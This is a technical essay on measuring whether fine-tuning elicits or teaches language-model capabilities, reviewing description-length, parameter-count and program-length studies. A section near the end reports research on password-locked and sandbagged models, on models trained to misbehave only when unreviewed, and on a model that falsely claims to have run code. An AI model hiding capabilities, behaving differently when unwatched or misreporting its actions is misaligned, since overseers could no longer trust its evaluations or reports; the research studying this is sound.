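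Needing several rules for one answer has the opposite effect, because it delays improvement. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies data generated by layers of rules, some much more common than others, where the learner picks up the common rules first. In its formula, accuracy is the share of rule uses that the learner has mastered, raised to a power, as it would be if each answer required several rules at once. If an answer takes four rules, a learner that has mastered half of all rule uses gets about 6% of answers right, and one that has mastered 90% gets about 66%. This late improvement makes EDL per example rise, so tasks with many steps may show the teaching signature more clearly than tasks made up of separate facts.

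Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, concludes from models of this kind that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects how often different situations occur. He also concludes that one cannot infer a learner's internal structure from its curve, because three mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. He acknowledges that his model leaves out generalization from one situation to another, which is a serious omission for language models. The caution still applies to EDL, because the formula above derives the EDL curve from the loss curve alone.

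Comparing two models on the same dataset avoids much of this problem. If one model's curve rises at first and the other's falls from the start, the frequencies of the concepts can't explain the difference, because they are the same for both. A single model's curve on a single task is much weaker evidence.

### How much one label can tell a model

For elicitation, Donoway and colleagues use the earlier toy model of a learner choosing from a list of candidate rules. They argue that a yes-or-no label can provide more than one bit of information because it may eliminate many rules at once, and they call the opposite view a common confusion. Some individual labels do provide more than one bit, but the average is at most one bit per label.

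Suppose there are eight equally likely rules, and the next question is one where a single rule predicts "yes" and the other seven predict "no". The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. If the answer is "yes", the label costs 3 bits and identifies the rule. But seven times out of eight the answer is "no", which costs log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, and leaves seven rules on the list. The expected information is

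(1/8) × 3 + (7/8) × 0.19 ≈ 0.54 bits

A question that splits the rules four against four is more useful, because either answer provides 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no question can provide on average.

Entropy is the average number of bits an ideal code needs for the label, and mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. The mutual information between the label and the rule equals the entropy of the label minus the entropy that remains once the rule is known, an identity that Whitney and colleagues also use. The remaining entropy can't be negative, so the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the label. The paper is therefore wrong to claim that the mutual information can be as large as log₂ m bits, where m is the number of rules, even if the label has little entropy. In the example, the mutual information and the entropy of the label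 are both 0.54 bits.

The formal proposition has a related problem. It assumes that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that the rules are divided evenly among the possible labels. Together, these assumptions imply that every label has exactly one rule, so there must be as many rules as labels. With a yes-or-no label, the proposition therefore covers only two rules, and identifying one of them takes exactly 1 bit. It doesn't cover the case that was supposed to be interesting, in which a label with few possible values picks one rule out of many. The paper also states a more general limit that doesn't assume an even split, which is that one example can contribute at most the logarithm of the number of labels. This limit holds only on average. The "yes" in the example contributes 3 bits, although the limit for a yes-or-no label is 1 bit.

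More importantly, selecting a skill still takes little information and reduces the information needed on every later input. A learner can identify one of eight rules from three questions that each halve the list, for a total of 3 bits. Suppose the rules also split evenly on each of 1,000 later questions. A learner that never worked out which rule applied would need 1 bit for each, or 1,000 bits in all, while one that had identified the rule would need none.

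A single example can also carry much more than one bit if its answer is longer than a single label. A 40-token answer with an average loss of half a bit per token carries 20 bits, in principle enough to pick one rule out of a million. One example can therefore elicit a capability, either because the answer contains enough information or because the list of plausible rules was short.

When a learner selects from a long list of possible rules and each label carries little information, selection can look like teaching. In an example from Whitney and colleagues, each input is a string of binary digits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the digits in a hidden subset of positions are ones, and 0 otherwise. With 20 digits there are about a million possible subsets. Each label provides at most 1 bit, so the learner needs at least 20 labels to identify the right subset. Until it has nearly that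 many, it can hardly do better than guessing, but then it can solve for the subset exactly and answer everything correctly. EDL per example stays close to zero at first, rises to about 1 bit at around 20 examples and falls after that, even though the correct rule was on the learner's list from the start.

One could reasonably object that a model with a million candidate rules doesn't have the capability in any useful sense, because "latent" should mean that the right rule is easy to select, not merely that it is on the list. On that reading, elicitation and teaching are two ends of a scale that measures how many bits are needed to get from the starting model to the skill.

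### Learning the answer format

Fine-tuning also teaches a model how to format its answers, such as writing "The answer is 12" rather than just "12". Donoway and colleagues show how this can distort the early part of the curve. Suppose the model's loss on the format starts at 5 bits per example and falls linearly to zero over the first 10 examples. Its loss on the answer starts 2 bits above its minimum, and this excess falls linearly to zero over 1,000 examples.

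If a cost starts at a bits and falls evenly to zero over m examples, EDL after n examples is a × n²/(2m) while the learning is in progress and a × m/2 once it is complete. (The paper's formula for the first phase gives twice this amount, because it counts every example at its initial loss when it adds up the codelength. The corrected version agrees with the paper's own total for the finished run.) Format learning thus contributes 25 bits in total and the capability 1,000. EDL per example is:

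| Training examples | 10 | 50 | 150 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring all tokens | 2.51 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| Scoring answer tokens only | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The model is learning a new capability throughout. But someone who scored all the tokens and tested datasets of 10 to 150 examples would see a steep fall and conclude that fine-tuning was eliciting something. Fine-tuning does elicit the phrase "The answer is", which the model could already write, but that phrase is unrelated to the capability under test. Scoring only the answer tokens removes the first peak.

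The choice of tokens to measure matters even more when the capability is latent. If eliciting the capability takes 3 bits and the format takes 25, a measurement of the full output would mostly reflect the format.

Separating the format from the skill is easy for multiple-choice questions and short numerical answers. It is harder for long worked solutions, where the reasoning steps are part of the skill but also follow a format. Donoway and colleagues suggest teaching the format beforehand, through clear instructions, solved examples in the prompt or earlier instruction tuning. But solved examples in a prompt may also elicit the capability. The later fine-tuning would then have a low EDL because the prompt had already elicited the capability.

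### Rare skills

EDL depends on average loss, so skills that are rarely needed have little effect on it. If learning a rule lowers the loss by D bits on a fraction π of all inputs, the average loss falls by π × D. A 2-bit improvement on one input in a million therefore lowers the average by 0.000002 bits. No realistic test would detect this, because even a held-out set of a million inputs would contain only about one that the rule affects.

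In the coupon model, rarity can greatly delay the information a concept adds to EDL, but it does not reduce the eventual total. A one-in-a-million concept worth 2 bits has added about half a bit on average after a million training examples, and almost all of its 2 bits after ten million. In practice, the error in the held-out loss, multiplied by ten million examples, would hide those 2 bits completely.

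A low EDL on a broad dataset is therefore not evidence that a model has failed to learn something specific and important. One could instead train on a dataset that contains only the rare skill. Donoway and colleagues say that EDL would still be small, because the skill would affect only a small fraction of the full test distribution. But their definition assumes that the training and held-out examples come from the same source, and the formula gives meaningless results if they don't. Suppose a model learns a rare skill from 1,000 examples with a codelength of 50 bits, and its loss on the broad test set is 1 bit per input. EDL would be 50 − 1,000 = −950 bits, which reflects the difficulty of the other inputs, not the skill. If the held-out examples were of the same skill and the final loss were zero, EDL would be 50 bits.

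## Fine-tuning experiments that separate elicitation from teaching

For *Bits That Count*, Donoway and her co-authors fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, which shares its name with a collection of simple children's stories. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. A model trained only on children's stories has had little chance to learn arithmetic, while the pretraining data for Llama and Qwen models must have included plenty of it. Fine-tuning on the same arithmetic problems could therefore teach arithmetic to the first kind of model and elicit it from a Llama or Qwen model.

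Donoway and colleagues preview the results in two sentences of their theory paper. They say both signatures, the steady fall for elicitation and the early rise for teaching, appeared across these models on arithmetic and reasoning. They measured EDL per token instead of per example, which doesn't change the shape of the curve if the answers are about equally long. They give no curves or error margins, which matter most for the small datasets where a rise would occur.

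### One example, a few bits

*Bits That Count* claims that a single example can be enough for a model to reach a large share of its maximum performance. The level of performance is the striking part, since using only one example already limits the number of bits. With one training example, EDL is the loss on that example minus the held-out loss after training on it, so it can't be larger than the loss on that example. If a model guesses evenly among four options, one multiple-choice question has an EDL of at most 2 bits, whatever the model learns from it.

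For a task like arithmetic, good performance after fine-tuning on one short answer is good evidence of elicitation. The two bits in that answer can't contain the multiplication table, so a model that then multiplies well must have got the skill from somewhere else.

The argument has two gaps. First, EDL counts only the information in the answers, because the receiver in the coding scheme already has the questions. If a question includes a long explanation of a rule and the answer is "B", the model might learn the rule from the question, and EDL would not count that information. This is unlikely for bare arithmetic problems, but it could happen in reading comprehension or science. Second, the choice of example can carry information. If experimenters try 1,000 examples and report the one that works best, their choice carries up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits, which is more than the example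 contains. Averaging over randomly chosen examples would avoid this.

### Shuffled answers

As a control, Donoway and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers among the questions, and EDL fell to near zero. Shuffling removes the link between each question and its answer but keeps the answer format and the frequency of each answer. If 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a model can still learn that from shuffled data. The near-zero EDL therefore suggests that learning the format and answer frequencies accounts for little of the EDL in the unshuffled runs.

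The shuffled-answer control is more convincing for teaching than for elicitation, because even a small EDL remaining after shuffling could exceed the few bits measured in elicitation. The control can show that EDL responds to learnable structure, but not whether the model knew that structure before training.

### Teaching the skill beforehand

To test that, experimenters need to control what the model knows. Donoway and colleagues did this by teaching a model a relevant skill before they measured EDL on the target task. Their example is multiplication taught through operator notation, presumably equations such as 6 × 7 = 42. With word problems as an illustrative target, the experiment works like this:

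1. Find a model for which the word problems show the teaching signature.
2. Train a copy of it on multiplication equations until it can solve them.
3. Fine-tune the original and the pre-taught copy on the word problems, with the same settings and the same range of dataset sizes.
4. Compare the two EDL curves.

Pre-teaching replaced the teaching signature with the elicitation signature and lowered the "information thresholds" by a factor of about 10 to 100.

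The preview does not define these thresholds. Elsewhere in the paper, pre-teaching shifts capacity thresholds, which are the number of bits per trainable parameter beyond which a small adapter does worse than full fine-tuning. The factor of 10 to 100 may therefore apply to the point where adapters start to do worse, not to the number of bits needed to learn the task.

This is still the strongest experiment of the set. The experimenters know which copy has the skill because they put it there, so they don't have to infer this from the EDL curve. Both copies also see the same target data, so differences in how common the concepts are can't explain the result.

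The change in the curve's shape is more informative than the drop in bits. In the coupon-collector model, knowing 90 or 99 of the 100 concepts beforehand lowers the curve by a factor of 10 or 100 but leaves its peak in the same place. Partial knowledge could therefore explain the drop in bits, but not a curve that falls from the start. That shape is better explained if pre-teaching left only one or two things to learn, such as that these word problems call for multiplication.

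However, pre-teaching on thousands of equations also gives the model practice with digits, typical answer lengths and answering with a bare number, which may itself lower EDL on the word problems. A third copy, trained on the same equations with shuffled answers, would get this practice without learning to multiply. If its EDL also fell sharply, multiplication would not be the main reason for the pre-taught copy's drop.

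Even a perfect version of the experiment would show only that prior knowledge lowers EDL, which is expected because the model has already received much of the information. Classifying an unknown case requires the reverse inference, from low EDL to prior knowledge, and this can fail when there is little to learn. For example, suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a new project has the code name "Kestrel". This is teaching, because the model could not have known the name, but EDL could still be low because the name takes perhaps 15 bits and one example may be enough to learn it.

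The experiment also compares only a model that has a skill with one that lacks it, while most real models know part of what a task requires. To test partial knowledge, one could teach copies of the model a quarter, half or three quarters of the multiplication table and see whether EDL falls gradually or drops suddenly as the share increases.

A skill taught in a short extra training phase may also behave differently from one acquired in pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that two training recipes can produce models that perform equally well on a capability at first but differ substantially after further fine-tuning. How long a model retains a capability depends partly on when it learned the capability and what else it was learning at the time. Multiplication taught in a short extra phase might therefore be easier or harder to elicit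 than multiplication learned from trillions of tokens of text.

### A prediction made before training

EDL can be computed only after training. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested whether a different measurement, made before fine-tuning, predicted how fast the model would learn. Their facts came from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms that gives each term a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (poor coordination).

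The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the codes of 800 terms, and its most likely answer was correct for only 22. They also drew 50 random answers per term according to the model's own probabilities, and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one was correct. They then trained a LoRA adapter on all 800 facts, each phrased in five ways, and tested the model after each of 20 passes through the data. By the end, it had learned 71.9% of the codes.

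Terms with latent knowledge took an average of 2.9 passes to learn, compared with 11.4 for terms without it. Among the terms with latent knowledge, those for which at least 10% of the random answers had been correct took an average of 1.0 pass, and the rest took 3.4.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also estimated the effect of latent knowledge with the popularity of each term held constant. They used a hazard ratio, which here compares how likely two groups of unlearned facts are to be learned in the next pass. The ratio for latent knowledge was about 2.7 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7), though the abstract gives 2.6. This is an average, because the ratio varied over the 20 passes.

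They call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but the evidence for that ranking is weak. The number of diseases linked to a term had a ratio of 2.4 *per standard deviation*, and its interval overlaps the one for latent knowledge. For two terms that differ by two standard deviations in disease links, the ratio would be about 5.9.

The study reports inconsistent results for how many codes the model eventually learned. A figure caption gives 98.4% for terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% for the rest, while the discussion gives 100% and 60%. The caption's numbers fit the other results better. Combined with the overall rate of 71.9%, they imply that about 8% of the terms had latent knowledge, which roughly agrees with the reported average learning time of 10.8 passes. About nine in ten of the codes the model learned were therefore ones it had shown no sign of knowing. Latent knowledge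 made learning faster, but the model could learn most of the codes without it.

The test for latent knowledge roughly measures the model's loss on a code before training. A code with a probability of 1/50 has a loss of 5.6 bits and a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 random answers, while a code with a probability of 1/1,000 has a loss of 10 bits and a 5% chance. Computing the loss directly would avoid the sampling noise. Part of the result is therefore expected, because a code with a probability of 5% needs less training to become the most likely answer than one with a probability of one in a million. The test still predicts learning speed, and a developer could use it to decide which facts need the most training.

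The method works only when lucky guesses are rare. In the earlier chemistry example, both models guess evenly among four options, so each would almost certainly give the correct letter at least once in 50 random answers and count as having latent knowledge.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating elicitation, because it tested the model on codes that were not in the fine-tuning data, which could therefore hardly have taught them. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the same model on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for the functions of genes, and tested it on 400 others. The model initially got 379 of these withheld codes wrong, and 22 of them became correct at some point during training. Latent knowledge strongly predicted which ones, with a hazard ratio of 13.7, although the interval is wide (4.4 to 42.6).

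Some of the 22 may have been fluctuations. A code counted if the model got it right after any one pass, even if the model got it wrong again later. Fine-tuning also disturbed what the model already knew. Of the 43 Gene Ontology codes it had right at the start, it later got 24 wrong at some point. If the correct code is the model's second choice, a small disturbance could briefly make it the first.

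These facts also show a limit of EDL. If all 18,961 codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology are equally likely, each carries 14.2 bits, so 800 unknown codes contain about 11,400 bits. But knowing the code for ataxia doesn't help with the code for a different symptom. With a held-out set of new terms, the held-out loss would barely fall and EDL would be close to zero, even though the model had learned hundreds of facts. With new phrasings of the training questions, EDL could be thousands of bits. For isolated facts, a low EDL may therefore mean only that the held-out set covered different facts from the training set.

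### Two kinds or two ends of a scale

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue for distinguishing two kinds of change. They call the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice its accessible support. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours already in this set more likely, and creates one if it adds new behaviours to the set. Their "creation" is roughly what teaching means here.

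The words "in practice" are necessary because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every sequence of tokens. Strictly speaking, it can already produce almost any answer, so no training would create a capability. Li and Liu therefore define reach relative to a budget for sampling, search and training. They distinguish behaviours that the model produces reliably, those that appear only in many attempts, and those that ordinary sampling can't be expected to reach because they require a series of unlikely steps.

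Their analysis also shows how training can produce a large jump in performance without creating anything. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. A common version penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a probability of 1/2 and the right one with 1/1,024, a ratio of 512. The right answer overtakes the wrong one when its reward advantage exceeds β × ln 512, or about 6.2β. At 6β the wrong answer is still ahead, and at 6.5β the right one is. A score that counts only the top answer would jump from zero to one, although the model could produce the right answer all along.

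But a boundary that depends on the number of attempts looks much like a point on a scale. If a model gives an answer with probability 1/k, which corresponds to a loss of log₂ k bits, it can be expected to produce that answer about once in k attempts. Fifty attempts are enough for answers with a loss of up to about 5.6 bits, and each doubling of the attempts adds one bit. The same code could be out of reach with 50 attempts and within reach with 10,000. With enough attempts, "within reach" also becomes meaningless. A model that guesses evenly among 18,961 codes has a 41% chance of hitting the correct one in 10,000 attempts, without knowing anything about it. A sensible definition of latent knowledge should require the model to do better than such guessing.

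Studies of reinforcement learning often use a test of this kind called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises the score for one attempt but not for a large k, it has probably only made existing solutions more frequent. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports that a modified training method improved pass@k even at large k on the 2025 and 2026 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The paper calls this an expansion of capability, but also describes it as eliciting reasoning capabilities that were present but dormant. Both descriptions can be true only if a model can have a dormant capability that doesn't appear even in many attempts. In that case, pass@k can't show that the capability was absent before training.

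The evidence so far fits a scale from elicitation to teaching better than two separate kinds of learning. Learning times for the medical codes rose from 1.0 to 3.4 to 11.4 passes as latent knowledge decreased. These averages don't settle the matter, because dividing any range into three groups gives three averages. To show two kinds, researchers would have to measure many tasks that were not selected as clear cases and find two clusters with few tasks in between. *Bits That Count* reports a large difference in information, but this doesn't establish such a gap if its tasks came from the two ends of the scale. The abstract uses the word "predominant" for the learning mechanism that the signatures indicate, which allows for mixtures.

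"Elicited" and "taught" can still be useful names for the two ends, as "hot" and "cold" are for temperature, but it must be clear how each case was labelled. If researchers call a task elicitation because its EDL is low and its curve falls, they can't then cite that task as evidence that elicitation has a low EDL and a falling curve. For an ordinary model on a reading comprehension task, researchers usually choose the label by judging what the model probably learned in pretraining. That judgement is often reasonable, but checking it directly requires searching the pretraining data. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how few parameters training has to change, which is a second measurement but not an independent label. Pre-teaching provides an independent label, at least for the skills that experimenters choose to teach.

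### Models with hidden capabilities

Models trained to hide a capability could provide more cases in which the capability is known to be present. Hofstätter et al. built models that show a capability only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise seem to lack it. A fair comparison would also need a model that performs equally badly because it never had the capability. If EDL works as claimed, fine-tuning both models on the same data should show the elicitation signature for the first and the teaching signature for the second. The preview of *Bits That Count* names no models with deliberately hidden capabilities.

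The results would need careful interpretation, because a model trained to give wrong answers starts with a higher loss than one that guesses. If it assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to the correct option in a four-option test, its loss on the first answer is about 10 bits, compared with 2 bits for guessing. EDL would then include the information needed to undo that training as well as any information about the skill.

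Some hidden capabilities are also harder to bring out than others. Hofstätter et al. developed a way of hiding capabilities that resists elicitation better than an ordinary password lock, though prompting could still reveal the capability under either method on multiple-choice questions. Comparing models that have the same skill behind locks of different strength would help test what EDL measures. If EDL rises with the strength of the lock, then it measures how accessible a skill is, and a high value doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

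The result would also depend on how the skill is elicited. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used 4, 8 or 16 worked examples to recover capabilities that had been deliberately suppressed. On a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, its method did better with 4 examples than full fine-tuning did with 16. The model had the capability in both cases, so the number of examples needed to elicit it depended on the training method as well as on what the model knew.

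## The smallest update that unlocks a capability

EDL measures how much information a model gained from its data in a particular training run. Another measure is the size of the smallest change to the model that produces a good score, regardless of how much data and training it takes to find that change. If a tiny change is enough, most of the skill must already have been in the model.

### Training a few random parameters

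In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Donoway and nine co-authors trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters and froze the rest. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is the share of full fine-tuning's improvement in score that this limited training achieves. For example, if a model scores 30% before fine-tuning and 80% after full fine-tuning, limited training that raises its score to 55% recovers half of the gap.

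Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That leaves very little room for a skill like multi-step reasoning, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

This argument is stronger because the parameters were chosen at random. Specifying a selection of the most useful ones would take extra information, since identifying one parameter out of 8 billion takes about 33 bits, twice as many as its new value. With a random choice, anyone can reproduce the update from just the new values and the random seed.

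The results are upper bounds on the number of parameters required. If training one set of 100 parameters recovers half the gap, the smallest sufficient number is at most 100, but a better set or better training might achieve the same with only 20. For the same reason, a failure with 100 parameters doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits how the share of the gap recovered changes with the number of trained parameters. The wide range of parameter counts suggests that the curve is logistic in their logarithm. If 100 parameters recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%, such a curve gives about 19% for 10 parameters and 81% for 1,000, so there is no number at which the capability suddenly becomes available. The same kind of curve fitted different tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. It can't predict a model's best score, because calculating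 the gap requires fully fine-tuning the model first.

An update that changes only a few parameters can still require a lot of data. It might take 100,000 examples to find good values for 100 parameters.

### Do models without the skill need more parameters?

The paper proposes its method as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching. Testing whether it can do so requires models whose abilities the experimenters know. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Donoway co-authored, reports a similar test on behaviours rather than capabilities.

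Researchers trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. For example, one version left out warnings about obvious dangers under that condition. Each version had a control model that always behaved well. The researchers tried ten kinds of attack prompt, but none distinguished the five models from their controls. They then fine-tuned every model on 450 examples of open misbehaviour, but let training change only a random fraction of the parameters.

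With 5% of the parameters trainable, each model with a hidden behaviour learned to show it openly faster than its control did. For most of the behaviours, the difference was largest at 3% to 10%. With too few trainable parameters, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behaviour, so the number of parameters is informative only in a middle range and when compared with a control. The absolute numbers vary a lot. Even 3% of an adapter with 10 million weights is 300,000 parameters, far more than the 10 to 100 that recovered up to half of the gap in the earlier paper. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress in long conversations. Kane and colleagues report that bringing this out fully took 15% to 25% of the adapter in one experiment, but 5% was enough in another.

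Kane and colleagues also tested a behaviour that occurs naturally in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. Training 5% of an adapter on examples of this brought the behaviour to 64% of the level produced by training the whole adapter. The same treatment had no effect for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large prompt search had not found in the model. But the model's developers may have trained it specifically not to do either, and that kind of resistance could look the same as absence. Kane and colleagues don't establish how often their method gives false positives or false negatives. All these models could also produce the behaviours and differed only in how readily they did so, so the results don't show that the method can detect a missing capability.

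### The shortest program for a task

Counting parameters leaves out other ways of changing what a model does, such as writing a better prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures all of these changes in the same unit, bits. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that later training only brings out what they already learned.

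The complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with parameters θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length of P for which score(P, θ) ≥ δ

A standalone program that solves 90% of school maths problems would have to contain arithmetic, planning and a good deal of English, but it may need only a few instructions if it can use a model that already has all of this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis as the claim that many tasks that otherwise need a long program need only a short one with access to a pretrained model.

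No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so their results are upper bounds too. Each program is a Python script together with any data it needs, and standard software libraries don't count toward its length. They built programs from three kinds of material:

- *Data:* The program contains compressed training examples. It uses the model to decompress them and trains the model on them as it goes, much as Bob does when he receives Alice's answers.
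- *Parameters:* The program contains the weights of an adapter, usually at 16 bits each.
- *Prompts:* The program contains a compressed prompt with worked examples, in some cases along with an explanation of the task.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts. If this program was a prompt, its script took up 3,704 bits, which leaves 654 bits, or about 82 bytes, for the prompt text. School mathematics can't fit into 82 bytes, so this is very good evidence that the program elicited an ability the model already had.

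Higher scores need much longer programs. A program of 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long, reached 78.4%, and even the longest programs did not score much higher. This explains some of the disagreement over whether fine-tuning is superficial, since one side can cite the first 40 points of improvement and the other the last six. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore report a curve of scores against program lengths instead of choosing a single target.

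Translation from English to French gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Instruction following took more information, with the models needing slightly more than 10⁷ bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable rules such as "use only lowercase".

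### Program length at three stages of training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and Olmo3-7B. They used each model with random parameters, after pretraining, and after post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

When Olmo3-7B had random parameters, no program raised its score above 1.1% on maths or 26.6% on instruction following. After pretraining, the best programs reached 67.6% on maths with 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 megabytes) and 68.5% on instruction following with 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (3 megabytes). SmolLM3 needed 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (about 6 gigabytes) to reach its best maths score, 58.4%.

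The figure of 6 gigabytes almost certainly overstates how much information SmolLM3 lacked. Three billion parameters of 16 bits each come to 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, so this program was evidently a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. A program could instead contain the compressed training data and repeat the fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the size of that dataset at 3 × 10⁷ bits, which is over 1,000 times smaller. The programs they tested that trained on the full dataset apparently scored lower, perhaps because they used a different range of learning rates. But such a program could use whichever settings worked best, so a few megabytes would probably have been enough.

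Post-training raised SmolLM3's best scores from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. It also meant that lengthening a program beyond about 10⁴ bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, hardly improved either model. The paper's conclusion gives this limit as less than a kilobyte. Since the scripts alone take up nearly half a kilobyte, a post-trained model needs little information beyond the question.

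Part of this drop is unsurprising, because the post-training data for both models included material for GSM8K and IFEval. The program no longer has to contain anything the models learned from that material. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the effect.

Some of the drop in program length may also have happened before post-training, because the models were trained further between the two checkpoints. The pretraining checkpoints come from the end of the first stage, and SmolLM3's developers then trained it on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began, about 85 times the 37.5 billion tokens used in post-training. Olmo3-7B was trained on another 150 billion tokens before post-training and 45 billion during it.

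### Would a forecaster get a warning?

The required program length could help with forecasting only if it falls before the model's unaided score rises, rather than at the same time. It can't fall later, because once the model reaches the target score without help, a program that just gives it the question is enough.

One example of an early fall comes from the end of pretraining. Olmo3-32B scored below 30% on maths unaided, but a program of about half a kilobyte brought it to 72.2%. Someone who knew this could have predicted that post-training would produce a high score. That prediction would help a developer decide how to test a base model, but it would not have forecast a new capability, because the model already had it.

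A forecast of that kind requires the program to get shorter during pretraining, while the model still fails the task. Three checkpoints are too few to tell whether this happens. Olmo3-7B trained on 5.93 trillion tokens between its random parameters and its pretraining checkpoint, with no measurement in between. The required length could have fallen gradually or dropped within a few thousand steps. Baherwani and colleagues found that capabilities can appear abruptly and at random times, so even a dozen evenly spaced checkpoints might not show whether the program got shorter before the capability appeared.

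The Pythia models, with 154 checkpoints per run, would allow a better test. Researchers could fix a target score, look for the shortest program that reaches it at each checkpoint, and compare that program's length with the model's unaided score. They would have to try the same programs at each checkpoint. Otherwise the length might appear to fall only because they searched harder at later checkpoints.

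### Compressing a finished update

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, start from a finished update and remove as much of it as they can. They train a LoRA adapter and then store its weights with less and less precision. To get below one bit per weight, they also delete parts of the adapter. After each step they load the compressed adapter back into the frozen model and calculate how much of the improvement survives:

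retained gain = (L₀ − L_compressed) / (L₀ − L_adapter)

L₀ is the held-out loss of the frozen model, L_adapter is the loss with the original adapter, and L_compressed is the loss with the compressed one. The behavioral rate is the size, in bits per weight of the original adapter, of the smallest compressed adapter that keeps at least 90% of the reduction in loss. If the original adapter lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.6, the compressed one may have a loss of at most 0.64.

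Adapters are very compressible. One adapter for Mistral-7B raised its GSM8K score by 61.5 points. The adapter kept 98.6% of that gain when compressed to about 2 bits per weight, and 85.7% at about 1 bit. Another compression method, also at about 1 bit, reproduced the weights slightly more accurately but kept only 3% of the gain, because it deleted rows that the model relied on. The size of a change in the parameters therefore predicts its effect poorly.

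### Why compression repaired a corrupted model

Compressing an update can even improve it. David and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 32,000 maths problems, pairing each problem with its correct final answer but a different problem's worked solution. The model's GSM8K score fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. They then deleted half of the adapter's 16 directions, the independent components that make up its update, and stored the rest at 1 bit per weight. The score rose to 82.9%, close to the 83.2% the model reached after training on the original solutions.

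David and colleagues explain this by an update that contains useful changes but goes too far. Suppose α is the fraction of the update that one applies, with 0 for none and 1 for all of it. The change in score is then roughly

gα − hα²/2

where g is the initial benefit and h determines how fast the harm grows. With g = 40 and h = 160, the full update costs 40 points, but a quarter of it gains 5. Storing the weights at 1 bit has a similar effect, because it shrinks the update.

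The strongest directions caused most of the harm, some of the middle ones helped, and the weakest had little effect. But even the strongest direction was useful when weakened. With that direction alone, the model scored 42.8% at full precision and 83.2% at 1 bit. Scaling the direction down achieved most of the same improvement. Scaling the whole update down to the size of its strongest direction left the score at 23.9%, so shrinkage alone doesn't explain the recovery.

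The same experiment on smaller models bears on the difference between elicitation and teaching. In these runs David and colleagues kept only the strongest direction, at 1 bit, and the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model differ slightly from those above:

| Qwen2.5 parameters | No fine-tuning | Corrupted training | Corrupted, then compressed | Clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.0% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 45.2% |
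| 1.5 billion | 51.6% | 13.6% | 59.0% | 67.6% |
| 3 billion | 60.4% | 17.4% | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| 7 billion | 75.6% | 22.8% | 80.8% | 81.0% |

The corrupted solutions could hardly teach a model to reason correctly. Yet training on them gave the largest model in the table 96% of the gain it got from clean training, compared with 78%, 46% and 9% for the smaller models. We would expect this pattern if the largest model mostly needed elicitation and the smallest needed teaching. David and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and the pattern may instead arise because compression damages the adapters of small models more. Compressing the clean adapters in the same way would help distinguish between these explanations.

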